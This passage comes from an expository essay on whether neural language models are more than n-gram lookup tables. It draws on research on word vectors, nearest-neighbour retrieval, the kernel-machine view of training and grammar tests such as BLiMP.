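The table helped more when it stored representations from a larger language model. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran such a model on the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, and saved the representations it computed. Their new model looks up the longest stored sequence that matches the latest tokens, much like backoff, and uses an Engram table if nothing matches. For models with 2.8 billion trainable parameters, the average score over nine benchmarks was 51.95 without a table, 52.43 with Engram and 53.86 with the larger model's representations. In a smaller model, Engram did slightly worse than no table (45.03 against 45.62), although a single test of yes-or-no questions accounts for the whole deficit.

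*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that has no n-gram table. It averages the embeddings of the last few tokens and adds this average to the network's representation if the two are similar. An average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector, and it has no record of what followed either phrase. The module still raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six existing models, with no further training. Some of the benefit of n-gram modules may therefore come from giving later layers information about the recent tokens again, not from stored phrases. The evidence for this is modest. The largest gain, on a set of hard science questions, was 13 more correct answers out of 198, by a model whose original score was close to chance. PopQA scores improved by 0.3 points at most, which is expected because the module stores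 no facts.

Each entry has a known address, so researchers can also change what a model retrieves for a particular phrase. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a way to update facts by storing an extra vector for each chosen sequence and adding it whenever that sequence occurs, without changing the original tables.

### How a defender could read the results

A defender of the n-gram comparison can make a good case from these results. A table addressed by two or three tokens took over more than half of the spare parameters without increasing overall loss. The experts it replaced may therefore have been doing similar work, and Cheng and colleagues describe the early layers as using a lot of computation to rebuild a lookup table. Zeroing the table also removes much of the obscure knowledge that makes these models impressive. On this view, an ordinary transformer already contains a large phrase table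 in an inconvenient form, and Engram only moves it elsewhere.

This is persuasive for names, set phrases and many facts, which a language model has to store and a separate component can hold. But equal loss doesn't mean that the table did the same work as the experts it replaced. The table may have improved the prediction of names while having fewer experts made other predictions worse. Loss also rose with still larger tables, which suggests that the experts did something the table could not.

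The rest of the network does more than backoff does, although the defender could reply that both merely select and combine entries. Backoff selects by a fixed rule that looks only at the latest tokens, while the network's selection depends on the wider context. The network can still answer most questions about a passage after the table is removed. It also has to handle sequences that never occurred in training, for which the hash functions still return rows, but ones whose contents other sequences determined.

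## How does a network predict after a context it has never seen?

A count-based model shortens an unseen context until it reaches one it has counts for. A neural network can keep the whole context and draw on other contexts that resemble it. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes a network that does this by giving each word an embedding, or vector, and predicting from these vectors.

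### From cats to dogs

Bengio and colleagues wanted a model that had seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in training to give "A dog was running in a room" a higher probability. An n-gram model learns almost nothing about the second sentence from the first, because the only word they share is "in". But "dog" and "cat" play similar roles, as do "room" and "bedroom". If the words in each pair have nearby vectors, the network gives them similar predictions, because a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output.

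Suppose a training text contains "the cat" and "the car" 100 times each, always followed by "slept", "ate" or "stalled". It never contains "the dog", but "dog" appears elsewhere, never directly before one of these verbs. From those other contexts, the network has learned a vector for "dog" close to the one for "cat". To keep the arithmetic short, this network has no hidden layer, ignores "the" and uses two-number vectors: (2, 0) for "cat", (1.8, 0.2) for "dog" and (0, 2) for "car".

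Each verb has two weights: (1.5, −0.5) for "slept", (1, −0.5) for "ate" and (−0.5, 1.5) for "stalled". A verb's score is the dot product of its weights and the vector. After "the dog", "slept" scores 1.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 2.6, "ate" scores 1.7 and "stalled" scores −0.6. Softmax turns these scores into the probabilities in the last row.

| Context | Counts (slept, ate, stalled) | Network's probabilities |
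|---|---|---|
| the cat | 72, 27, 1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 |
| the car | 2, 2, 96 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |
| the dog | no entry | 0.69, 0.28, 0.03 |

Backing off doesn't help the count table much here. The counts for "dog" alone include none of the three verbs, so the model falls back on how common each verb is overall. "Stalled" is the most common, with 97 of the 200 occurrences, so the model treats it as the most probable verb after "dog".

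The network is then trained on one more example of "the cat slept". Gradient descent increases the weights of "slept" by the step size times the error (1 − 0.72 = 0.28) times the vector for "cat". With an unrealistically large step size of 0.5, the first weight of "slept" rises from 1.5 to 1.78, and the first weights of the other two verbs fall. The probability of "slept" after "the dog" rises from 0.69 to 0.85, while the probabilities after "the car" don't change. The same example would add nothing specific to dogs to a count table.

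Bengio and colleagues compared their network with the best n-gram models of the time. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, the network reached a test perplexity of 252 when they averaged its predictions with those of a trigram model. The best n-gram model, which sorted words into 500 classes, reached 312. The difference was smaller on a larger collection of news text, 109 against 117. Training on that collection took three weeks on 40 processors.

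The network keeps its advantage when both models see the same number of previous words. On the Brown corpus, with two words of context, a network by itself had a perplexity of 293, compared with 323 for a Kneser-Ney trigram model. With four words, the network improved to 279 and the Kneser-Ney model only to 321.

### Where the vectors come from

A defender of the n-gram comparison can reply that the vectors are made from counts. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors because they occur near the same words, so perhaps the network stores a table of co-occurrences in another format.

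For one well-known method this is almost literally true. Word2vec, released in 2013, learns word vectors by training them to distinguish real pairs of nearby words from random pairs. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the vectors must be when training succeeds completely. Each word has one vector w for its use as a word and another, c, for its use as a neighbour. If the vectors are long enough, then for every pair:

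w · c = log( count(w, c) × N / (count(w) × count(c)) ) − log k

N is the total number of pairs in the text, and k is the number of random pairs used for each real one. The first term, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text has a million pairs, of which 1,000 include "cat" and 100 include "purr". By chance, 0.1 of them would include both. If 20 do, that is 200 times as many, and the pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3.

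Levy and Goldberg also used rows of a simplified version of this table as word vectors, without training a model. These vectors did better than word2vec on two word-similarity tests and one of two analogy tests. So for comparing single words, counts can be as good as a trained model.

The equation is exact only when the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table with 36 billion cells, while two sets of 1,000-number vectors contain about 380 million numbers, so this table is compressed much like the bigram table inside a transformer. For a pair that never occurs, the formula gives the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and no finite vectors can produce that. The model instead gives the pair a value that depends on the other pairs its two words occur in.

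Recent theory extends the objection to large language models. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied hierarchies of categories, such as owl, bird and animal. Starting from the observation that words close together in such a hierarchy tend to occur together more often, they proved that the main directions along which word vectors vary should separate the broadest categories first, such as plants from animals, then narrower ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern both in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score possible next tokens. Because word co-occurrence can produce this pattern, finding a hierarchy inside a language model is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

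In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did the same for time and place. In language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues showed that a circle follows if the number of times two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They then deleted every count of one month with another from the table and computed the vectors again, and the circle remained. The months' counts with other words are enough to put them in order, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August".

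This result partly supports the objection, because the circle does come from counts of word pairs. But it also weakens the objection. The January–February cell had been emptied, so the closeness of "January" and "February" came from many other cells together, and no count-based model with backoff would have combined them in that way.

These theories describe a single fixed vector for each word, whereas a transformer changes a word's representation according to the context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and a fixed vector has to represent both. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, a language model's representations of the months moved closer to forming a circle from layer to layer. They don't yet have a theory that explains this.

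Vectors made from counts also aren't always good enough for predicting text. Bengio and colleagues report that fixing their word vectors in advance, using the main patterns in a table of co-occurrences, didn't work, but learning the vectors together with the rest of the network did. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tested how far co-occurrence explains learning in a different setting. Its models were trained on child-directed speech in which a word had one token for its appearance in the scene and another for its use in speech. Early in training, how much the scene token helped to predict the speech token depended largely on how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements did not follow those counts.

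### Learning a map from a list of pairs

The defender is right that the text, along with the network's design and random starting point, determines everything a network learns from it, but that doesn't make the network a table of the text. Similarly, a list of distances between neighbouring towns can be enough to draw a map, from which one can measure distances that are not on the list.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tests almost exactly this. The experiment used a graph in which many separate chains of points lead out from a central hub. The training data listed pairs of adjacent points, in both directions, so each example was a bigram. The names of the points followed no pattern, and the obvious way to learn the data was to memorise each pair.

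In a second task, the model received the far end of a chain and had to predict the first point on the way there from the hub. The two points were up to ten steps apart and never appeared together in the list. Someone using the list would have to trace the chain back one link at a time. The researchers trained transformers on the list and on the right answer for 75% of the chains, without showing them the steps in between. On the remaining chains, the models chose the first point with up to 100% accuracy, in networks of as many as 50,000 points.

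Points on the same chain had ended up with similar vectors, so the model could choose the neighbour of the hub that was most similar to the far end. The similarity appeared even when the researchers trained a model only on the list of pairs. When they fixed the vectors at random values, models of the same designs could still memorise the pairs but failed to find paths.

In small examples, the models learned the memorised list in about two training steps and the map-like arrangement in about 100. The difficulty or size of a lookup table therefore doesn't explain the arrangement, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say they don't fully understand why it happens. They found that it matches the dominant patterns in the table of pairs, so one could compute it from the counts by ordinary algebra. So far they have shown the effect only with artificial data. They expect this kind of storage to be less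 precise than a list, and it may make a model "remember" connections that don't exist.

### When counting wins

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that how well transformers learn from text generated by an n-gram table depends on whether the table's entries are related to one another. If transformers were n-gram tables inside, they should be especially good at learning from such text whether or not the entries are related.

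They generated strings from two kinds of random n-gram model. In the first, the probabilities after each context were arbitrary, so "a b c" and "a b d" could have completely different continuations. In the second, every symbol had a vector, and a single formula computed the probabilities from the vectors of the recent symbols, so contexts made of similar symbols had similar continuations. They trained several kinds of model on 50,000 strings from each source. These included count-based methods such as add-λ smoothing, which adds a small constant λ to every count, and a "neural n-gram" model, a small network with a fixed window like Bengio's.

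Each score below is a model's extra loss on a whole string compared with the true source, so a perfect model would score zero.

| Source | n | Symbols | Count-based | Transformer | Neural n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Arbitrary | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Shared formula | 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Shared formula | 8 | 64 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
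| Shared formula | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

Counting did far better than the transformer on the arbitrary sources. A 6-gram source with 16 symbols has about a million contexts, and when they are unrelated, what a model learns about one is useless for the rest. A network that generalizes from one context to another will therefore make wrong predictions. When the contexts share a formula, generalizing gives the transformer an advantage, but only once there are too many contexts for counting to work well. In the smaller cases, including all those with n = 4, counting still did slightly better.

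Svete and Cotterell proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but this experiment shows that transformers do not readily learn arbitrary ones. Natural language is less arbitrary, since what follows "the cat" tells us a good deal about what follows "the dog".

### A fixed window without counts

The neural n-gram model had the best score in every row with a shared formula, even though it uses only the last n−1 symbols. That limit makes it an n-gram model in one sense, but it contains no counts. People who call a language model an n-gram model often conflate the limited context with the use of counts, and a design from late 2026 helps to separate them.

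Das and colleagues call their design, which has no attention heads, a tree-gram. It gives each token in a fixed window a learned vector, then merges neighbouring vectors by multiplying them element by element and passing the result through a learned matrix and a small feed-forward network. Each layer roughly halves the number of vectors, so a window of 32 tokens needs five layers. A second pass brings the combined information back down to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

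The lowest loss possible with a given number of tokens is hard to measure directly, because long contexts are too rare to count. The comparison therefore uses an estimate from large neural networks of several designs, which all reached nearly the same loss when given the same number of tokens. On TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, tree-grams matched this estimate up to about n = 8, where n includes the token being predicted. They did much better than the count-based methods, including infini-gram, and better than earlier neural n-gram models.

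With longer windows, tree-grams fell behind deep transformers with the same parameter count, context and number of training steps. At short lengths, tree-grams still did better than very shallow transformers. Das and colleagues caution that the difference may partly reflect training methods, which researchers have refined for years for transformers but not at all for tree-grams. Another possible reason is that an attention head can choose distant tokens based on what they are, while a tree-gram mostly combines neighbours.

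A model with a short fixed window can predict about as well as is possible from that window, as long as it doesn't rely on counting. Old n-gram models were weak at seven tokens of context mainly because they needed a separate entry for each context.

### Prediction as retrieval

There is a broader version of the comparison that accepts all this. Perhaps a language model does not look up exact matches, but it still finds similar passages in its training text and combines what came next. Statisticians have a standard formula for predicting this way, called kernel smoothing:

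prediction = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

The prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes yᵢ of all the stored examples. The kernel K measures how similar each example's input xᵢ is to the new input x, and more similar examples get more weight.

An n-gram model without smoothing is the special case where K is 1 if two contexts end in the same n−1 tokens and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to the ordinary ratio of counts. Other choices of K allow partial matches, so the predictions depend on how K measures similarity.

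Shalizi, crediting a 2019 paper by Tsai and colleagues, explains that attention is also a form of kernel smoothing. The kernel is the exponential of the score between a query and a key, and the values are the outcomes being averaged. But an attention head averages over tokens in the prompt, not over training examples, which the model doesn't keep. Shalizi adds that many able researchers spent years on kernel methods without getting results anything like those of large language models, which suggests that the formula by itself explains little of the models' success.

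Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a model that does keep its training text. They ran a trained transformer over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and stored its representation of every context, together with the token that came next. To make a prediction, the system does the following:

1. It computes the transformer's representation of the new context.
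2. It finds the 1,024 stored contexts with the closest representations.
3. It gives each one a weight of e raised to minus its distance, and adds up the weights for each next token.
4. It mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction, giving the retrieved tokens a weight of about a quarter.

This lowered the test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. In one test passage, about a New Zealand rugby team that toured Britain in the 1880s, the next word after "impact on the" was "development". The transformer gave it a probability of 0.124. In several stored passages, the same three words were followed by "development", "district" or "game". The system put nearly all the weight on a passage about the same tour and gave "development" a probability of 0.998.

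Another experiment compared retrieving similar contexts from a large dataset with training on that dataset. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens, with retrieval from a set of 3 billion, had a perplexity of 13.73 (lower is better). The same design trained on all 3 billion tokens, without retrieval, had a perplexity of 15.17. This is the best evidence for the retrieval view, because searching the larger dataset improved prediction more than training on it did.

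But the nearest-neighbour search could find similar contexts only because a neural network had already learned what makes contexts similar. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed the transformer with an n-gram model instead, perplexity improved by only 0.2. (Infini-gram's larger gains came from searching far more text for matches of any length.) Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a transformer until it had memorised the whole training text, but the memorised text was of little use without a good way to tell which parts were relevant. Mixing in this transformer improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the nearest-neighbour search on the same data.

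Larger networks also gained less from the search. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the search reduced perplexity by 15% (from 14.84 to 12.55) for the smallest standard GPT-2 model, but by only 8% (from 10.56 to 9.76) for a model nearly seven times as large.

### Every trained network as a kernel machine

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has made the most general argument that networks retrieve. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that the output y of a trained network for an input x has this form:

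y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The sum covers the training examples, b is the output before training, and aᵢ depends on how wrong the network was about example i. The proof tracks how each training step changes the output for x. A step on example i moves the parameters in the direction that improves the prediction for that example. This also changes the output for x, by an amount that depends on how similarly the outputs for x and example i respond to changes in the parameters. K adds up this similarity over all of training.

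For example, the extra "the cat slept" raised the score of "slept" after "the dog" by 0.5 × 0.28 × 3.6, or about 0.50, where 3.6 is the dot product of the vectors for "cat" and "dog". The dot product for "cat" and "car" is zero, so the score of "slept" after "the car" stayed the same. The trained network is the sum of such contributions over every step.

Domingos concludes that deep networks memorise their training data and match new inputs against it. He doubts that they discover new representations, because the features they compare come from a function fixed in advance. He also thinks this matching explains why networks can fail on inputs far from any training example.

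The theorem is sound, and later work has generalized it. It assumes infinitely small training steps, but *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for ordinary steps, as a sum with one kernel machine per step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to training methods used in practice, including Adam, but only for the average output and for networks without abrupt changes of slope. It too describes prediction as retrieving and combining stored features.

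But the conclusion about representations does not follow. In an ordinary kernel machine, someone chooses K before training. In a network, K depends on the parameters throughout training, so nobody can calculate it without training the network. Guo and colleagues note that K changes as the network learns, and that good networks do much better than versions whose kernel stays fixed from the start. A network that learns which inputs to treat as similar has learned a representation, even if we call its formula a kernel machine. Domingos himself remarks that the weights aᵢ depend on the new input, which they do not in an ordinary kernel machine.

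The theorem also can't settle what any particular network can do, because it applies both to a network that has memorised a list of sums and to one that has learned to add. In the second network, two sums with no digits in common can be close together, because the same parameters produce both answers. Domingos gives the similar example of a wave, whose peaks are alike in this sense however far apart they are. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks extrapolated perfectly to distant inputs in simple cases but failed in more complex ones, so we can't predict from the formula alone whether a network will succeed on such inputs.

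The remaining part of the retrieval claim, that training examples shape every prediction and some shape it more than others, would be true of almost anything that learns from examples. It is more informative to know which contexts a network treats as alike. For example, it could group "The keys to the cabinet" with contexts that end in a singular noun or with contexts that have a plural subject.

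## Do networks learn grammar that counts of adjacent words cannot supply?

To treat "The keys to the cabinet" as plural, a network needs something like a rule of grammar. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that word statistics could not supply one. He compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless

Chomsky assumed that nobody had ever used either string, or any part of one, in English. A statistical model would therefore reject both for the same reason. Yet English speakers accept the first as grammatical, though it is nonsense, and reject the second. The linguist Jon Sprouse and colleagues (2018) add that speakers say the second in a flat voice, like a list, and have trouble remembering it.

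The argument holds for plain counts, which give every unseen pair of words a probability of zero. Fernando Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that it does not hold for statistical models in general, and that Good and Turing's smoothing method was already in print when Chomsky wrote. Smoothing alone would not help much here. The two strings contain the same words, so a model that backs off to word frequencies gives them nearly the same probability. Pereira instead used a bigram model with 16 hidden classes:

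P(next word | current word) = Σ_c P(c | current word) × P(next word | c)

In this model, each word belongs to each class with some probability, and each class has its own distribution of next words. Training finds the classes that best predict the text, so nobody has to label them. If "green" mostly belongs to a class that nouns tend to follow, "ideas" gets a reasonable probability after "green" even if the pair never occurs in the training text. Trained on newspaper text, the model made Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order.

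A very simple statistical model can therefore distinguish the two strings. But Pereira's model still uses only adjacent words, and Chomsky's sentence has an ordinary sequence of parts of speech: two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb. To distinguish it from its reverse, a model has to generalise from some words to others, as networks do with shared word vectors, but it doesn't have to connect words that are far apart.

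### The noun next to the verb

Agreement between a subject and its verb often does require such a connection. These sentences adapt an example from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*:

- The girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks it will rain.
- The girls you met yesterday through her friends think it will rain.

A 5-gram model predicts the verb from the previous four words, "yesterday through her friends", which are the same in both sentences. Suppose the training text never contains "through her friends", but has "her friends think" 30 times and "her friends thinks" twice, in sentences such as "one of her friends thinks so". The model backs off to "her friends" and makes "think" 15 times as probable as "thinks" in both sentences, so it gets one right and one wrong. An 8-gram model's context would include the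 subject, but those seven words would almost certainly never appear together in the training text either, so the model would back off to the same two words.

English speakers get both right because the words between subject and verb belong to a phrase about the girl or girls. Linguists call this nesting of phrases inside phrases hierarchical structure.

Researchers test for this kind of grammatical knowledge with minimal pairs. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The two sentences have about the same length and nearly the same words because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are.

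### Agreement in nonsense

A model could still choose the right verb form from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it only needs to have learned that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. Gulordava and colleagues removed this cue by replacing each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in real sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where "finds" still has to be singular. At least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

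They tested LSTMs, the most successful kind of recurrent network, in four languages. One version could read only five tokens at a time. The table shows accuracy on the nonsense sentences.

| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common form | 54.1% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| 5-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| LSTM limited to five tokens | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
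| LSTM with no fixed limit | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |

The 5-gram model did about as well as a rule that ignores the sentence and picks the more common form of the verb or adjective. The LSTM with the short window did much better, so much of the 5-gram model's failure came from counting exact strings rather than from its short window. In some sentences the window still included the first word of the agreeing pair, and in Italian a nearer adjective often has the same singular or plural ending. Removing the window limit improved the LSTM's accuracy further in every language.

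Italian speakers scored 88.4% on the same Italian nonsense sentences, only about three points above the LSTM. Both did worse when nouns of the opposite number came between the two words that had to agree. The English result is less certain because the researchers found only 41 suitable English sentences to start from.

### A wider test of English

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests more than agreement. Its 67,000 minimal pairs, generated from templates that linguists wrote, cover 12 areas of English grammar. The paper compares a 5-gram model built from 3.1 billion tokens of news with an LSTM trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia and with GPT-2, a transformer trained on roughly 8 billion tokens of web text.

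| Area | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 61.2% | 69.8% | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3% | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| "Themselves" and similar words | 47.9% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Which objects a verb can take | 71.9% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Limits on forming questions | 57.2% | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

The LSTM beat the 5-gram model overall, although it was trained on less than 3% as much text. The neural and 5-gram models differed most clearly when an adjective came between "that" and the noun. The next word should be "man", not "men", after both "Ron saw that" and "Ron saw that nice". Adding the adjective lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, but lowered the neural models' accuracy by only three to five.

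But the networks had not fully learned the rules. GPT-2's accuracy dropped by 22 points when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". All the models could tell when a question lacked a gap that it needed, but they failed when a sentence had a gap where none was allowed, although a model that had learned how question words relate to gaps should manage both.

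GPT-2 is old, and *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that includes BLiMP scores from 25 papers, reports that larger models and models trained on more text generally do better. However, *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested 77 open models on Quebec French and found that they had mastered frequent, regular rules but still had trouble with more complex ones, including long-distance dependencies.

### Learning without direct examples

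A model might pass these tests because its training text contains many sentences with the same structure. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) removed such sentences before training. The poverty of the stimulus argument, also Chomsky's, is that children hear too few examples of some constructions to work out the rules, so they must be born with knowledge specific to language.

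To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front, although "did" comes first. Questions that show this have a relative clause inside the subject, and by one estimate they make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yang and colleagues tested four such phenomena with a total of 4,500 minimal pairs. An asterisk marks the ungrammatical sentence.

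- **Question formation:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" / *"Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- **Islands,** which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" / *"Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding,** which governs what "himself" and "herself" refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" / *"The boy said the girl likes himself"
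- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" / *"Who do you wanna laugh?"

The training sets had 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. Children hear very roughly 10 to 50 million words by the age of five. In the sets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. A program deleted every question with a relative clause in its subject, and every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself". For islands and "wanna", there were no direct examples that the program could identify and remove. The researchers then checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences for each rule by hand, looking for direct examples, and found none for questions and six for binding.

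The next table shows accuracy after training on the filtered text.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 50M | LSTM, 10M | LSTM, 50M | 5-gram, 10M | 5-gram, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 74.7% | 82.9% | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 45.8% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 49.8% | 55.4% | 45.3% | 43.1% |
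| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 65.3% | 63.6% | 77.4% | 74.6% |

A score somewhat above 50% is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar. Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words, but the 5-gram model also scored above chance on three of them and beat the transformer at question formation.

The transformer's advantage over the 5-gram model grew with more text. On unfiltered text, the transformer's average over the four phenomena rose from 60.3% with 10 million words to 74.7% with 100 million, while the 5-gram model's rose only from 54.9% to 59.6%. Filtering made little difference to the transformers. With 50 million words, they scored 65.1% on binding without direct examples and 62.1% with them, so they must have learned what they knew from simpler sentences. The comparison is less informative about question formation,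 because the transformers scored close to chance with or without filtering.

### Which sentences the models got right

Results for each type of sentence are more revealing. The first three columns below give results for models trained on 100 million words of unfiltered text. The last column is for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was asked to pick the grammatical sentence, a different test from comparing probabilities.

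| Type | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island: "after seeing …" | 80.4% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Island: "whether he likes …" | 75.0% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| Island: "Ruth who helped …" | 36.2% | 62.1% | 65.4% | 96.4% |
| Question: "the man who did read …" | 47.2% | 50.3% | 57.7% | 99.8% |
| Question: "the man who the boy did see" | 62.2% | 41.5% | 47.9% | 99.8% |
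| Question: "the man the boy did see" | 63.0% | 43.6% | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Binding: nearby noun | 37.0% | 87.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Binding: noun inside another phrase | 49.8% | 64.7% | 55.1% | 99.4% |
| "Wanna" | 73.6% | 82.1% | 92.1% | 91.6% |

Adjacent words can explain much of the 5-gram column. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" has an odd ending, so a 5-gram model can assign it a low probability without representing islands. For "Ruth who helped", adjacent words favor the ungrammatical sentence. "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is ungrammatical but ends in the ordinary phrase "like the girl", whereas the grammatical "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" ends abruptly. This probably explains why the 5-gram model scored well below chance on this item.

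The sentences in some "wanna" pairs differ only in the question word, so a few counts for openings such as "Who does" and "When does" could determine most of the answers. With 50 million words, the 5-gram model scored 74.6% on "wanna" with filtering and 5.8% without it, a difference that a rule of grammar would not produce.

The small transformers may have used a shortcut too. Their binding scores are roughly what they would get by matching "himself" or "herself" to the nearest noun. This rule gives the right answer in "The boy said the girl likes herself" but the wrong one in "The woman said that the man who helped the girl likes himself". The set on which the transformer scored only 55.1% included sentences of the second kind. GPT-2 had the same pattern, with 95.6% and 59.4%. GPT-5.4 did not, so language models don't inevitably rely on this shortcut.

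### Grammar inside the network

Minimal pairs don't entirely separate grammar from probability, the distinction that originally concerned Chomsky. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) therefore looked at the internal activations of 25 models. For each model, they averaged the representations of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical sentences separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its representation lies towards the grammatical side.

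They built the probe from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It worked on 13% of the 67 sets of sentences for the smallest model and on 94% for one with 14 billion parameters. They also built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had been detecting probability, accuracy should have dropped sharply, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Some probes did respond to other properties, such as plausibility, though much less often than to grammar.

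A probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the units that respond most to each grammatical rule in the BLiMP benchmark. Switching off the top 1% of these units lowered accuracy on the rule by an average of 7.6 points, while switching off random units lowered it by 1.7. In one of the seven models, the effect was close to zero. The units for subject–verb agreement also overlapped with those for agreement in pairs such as "these dogs", whereas an n-gram table has separate entries for the two.

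Together with the behavioural tests, this is good evidence that networks learn grammatical categories and relations that no 5-gram table contains. It is weaker evidence that they follow the general rules linguists describe, which allow phrases to nest inside one another without limit. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, found that recurrent networks could handle longer distances between subject and verb than they had seen in training. They concluded that such networks may learn nesting up to a limited depth without learning a general rule for it.

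### What children do with less

GPT-5.4's scores provide little evidence about how children learn, because large models are trained on far more language than any child hears. Even GPT-2's training text contained more than 100 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The small transformers are a fairer comparison, and they learned more slowly than children do. In the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at age four to 89.4% at six, and their accuracy on questions rose from 38% to 80% between about three and six. After training on 50 million words of unfiltered text, the transformers scored 62.1% on binding and 54.1% on questions. The tests differed, since children had to act out or produce sentences.

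Yang and colleagues also tried three ways of helping transformers learn grammar. They trained some on nested brackets first, guided the attention of others with the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made others attend mainly to recent words early in training. Some of these changes, especially guided attention, improved scores on broader grammar tests, but the gains on the four phenomena were small and inconsistent.

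Children might do better because they are born with knowledge of grammar, because they learn more efficiently in general, or because they get more out of what they hear. Pereira argued in 2000 that any learner needs some restrictions to generalise from limited data, but that those restrictions don't have to be specific to language.

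## Can a network learn a rule instead of a table of answers?

English grammar makes it hard to tell whether a network has learned a rule, because a shortcut such as matching "himself" to the nearest noun often gives the right answer too. Arithmetic is a better test, because a rule for addition gives every sum, while a table gives only the sums someone entered.

### Filling in the missing sums

Researchers usually test this with modular addition, which works like a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 20 = 7. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

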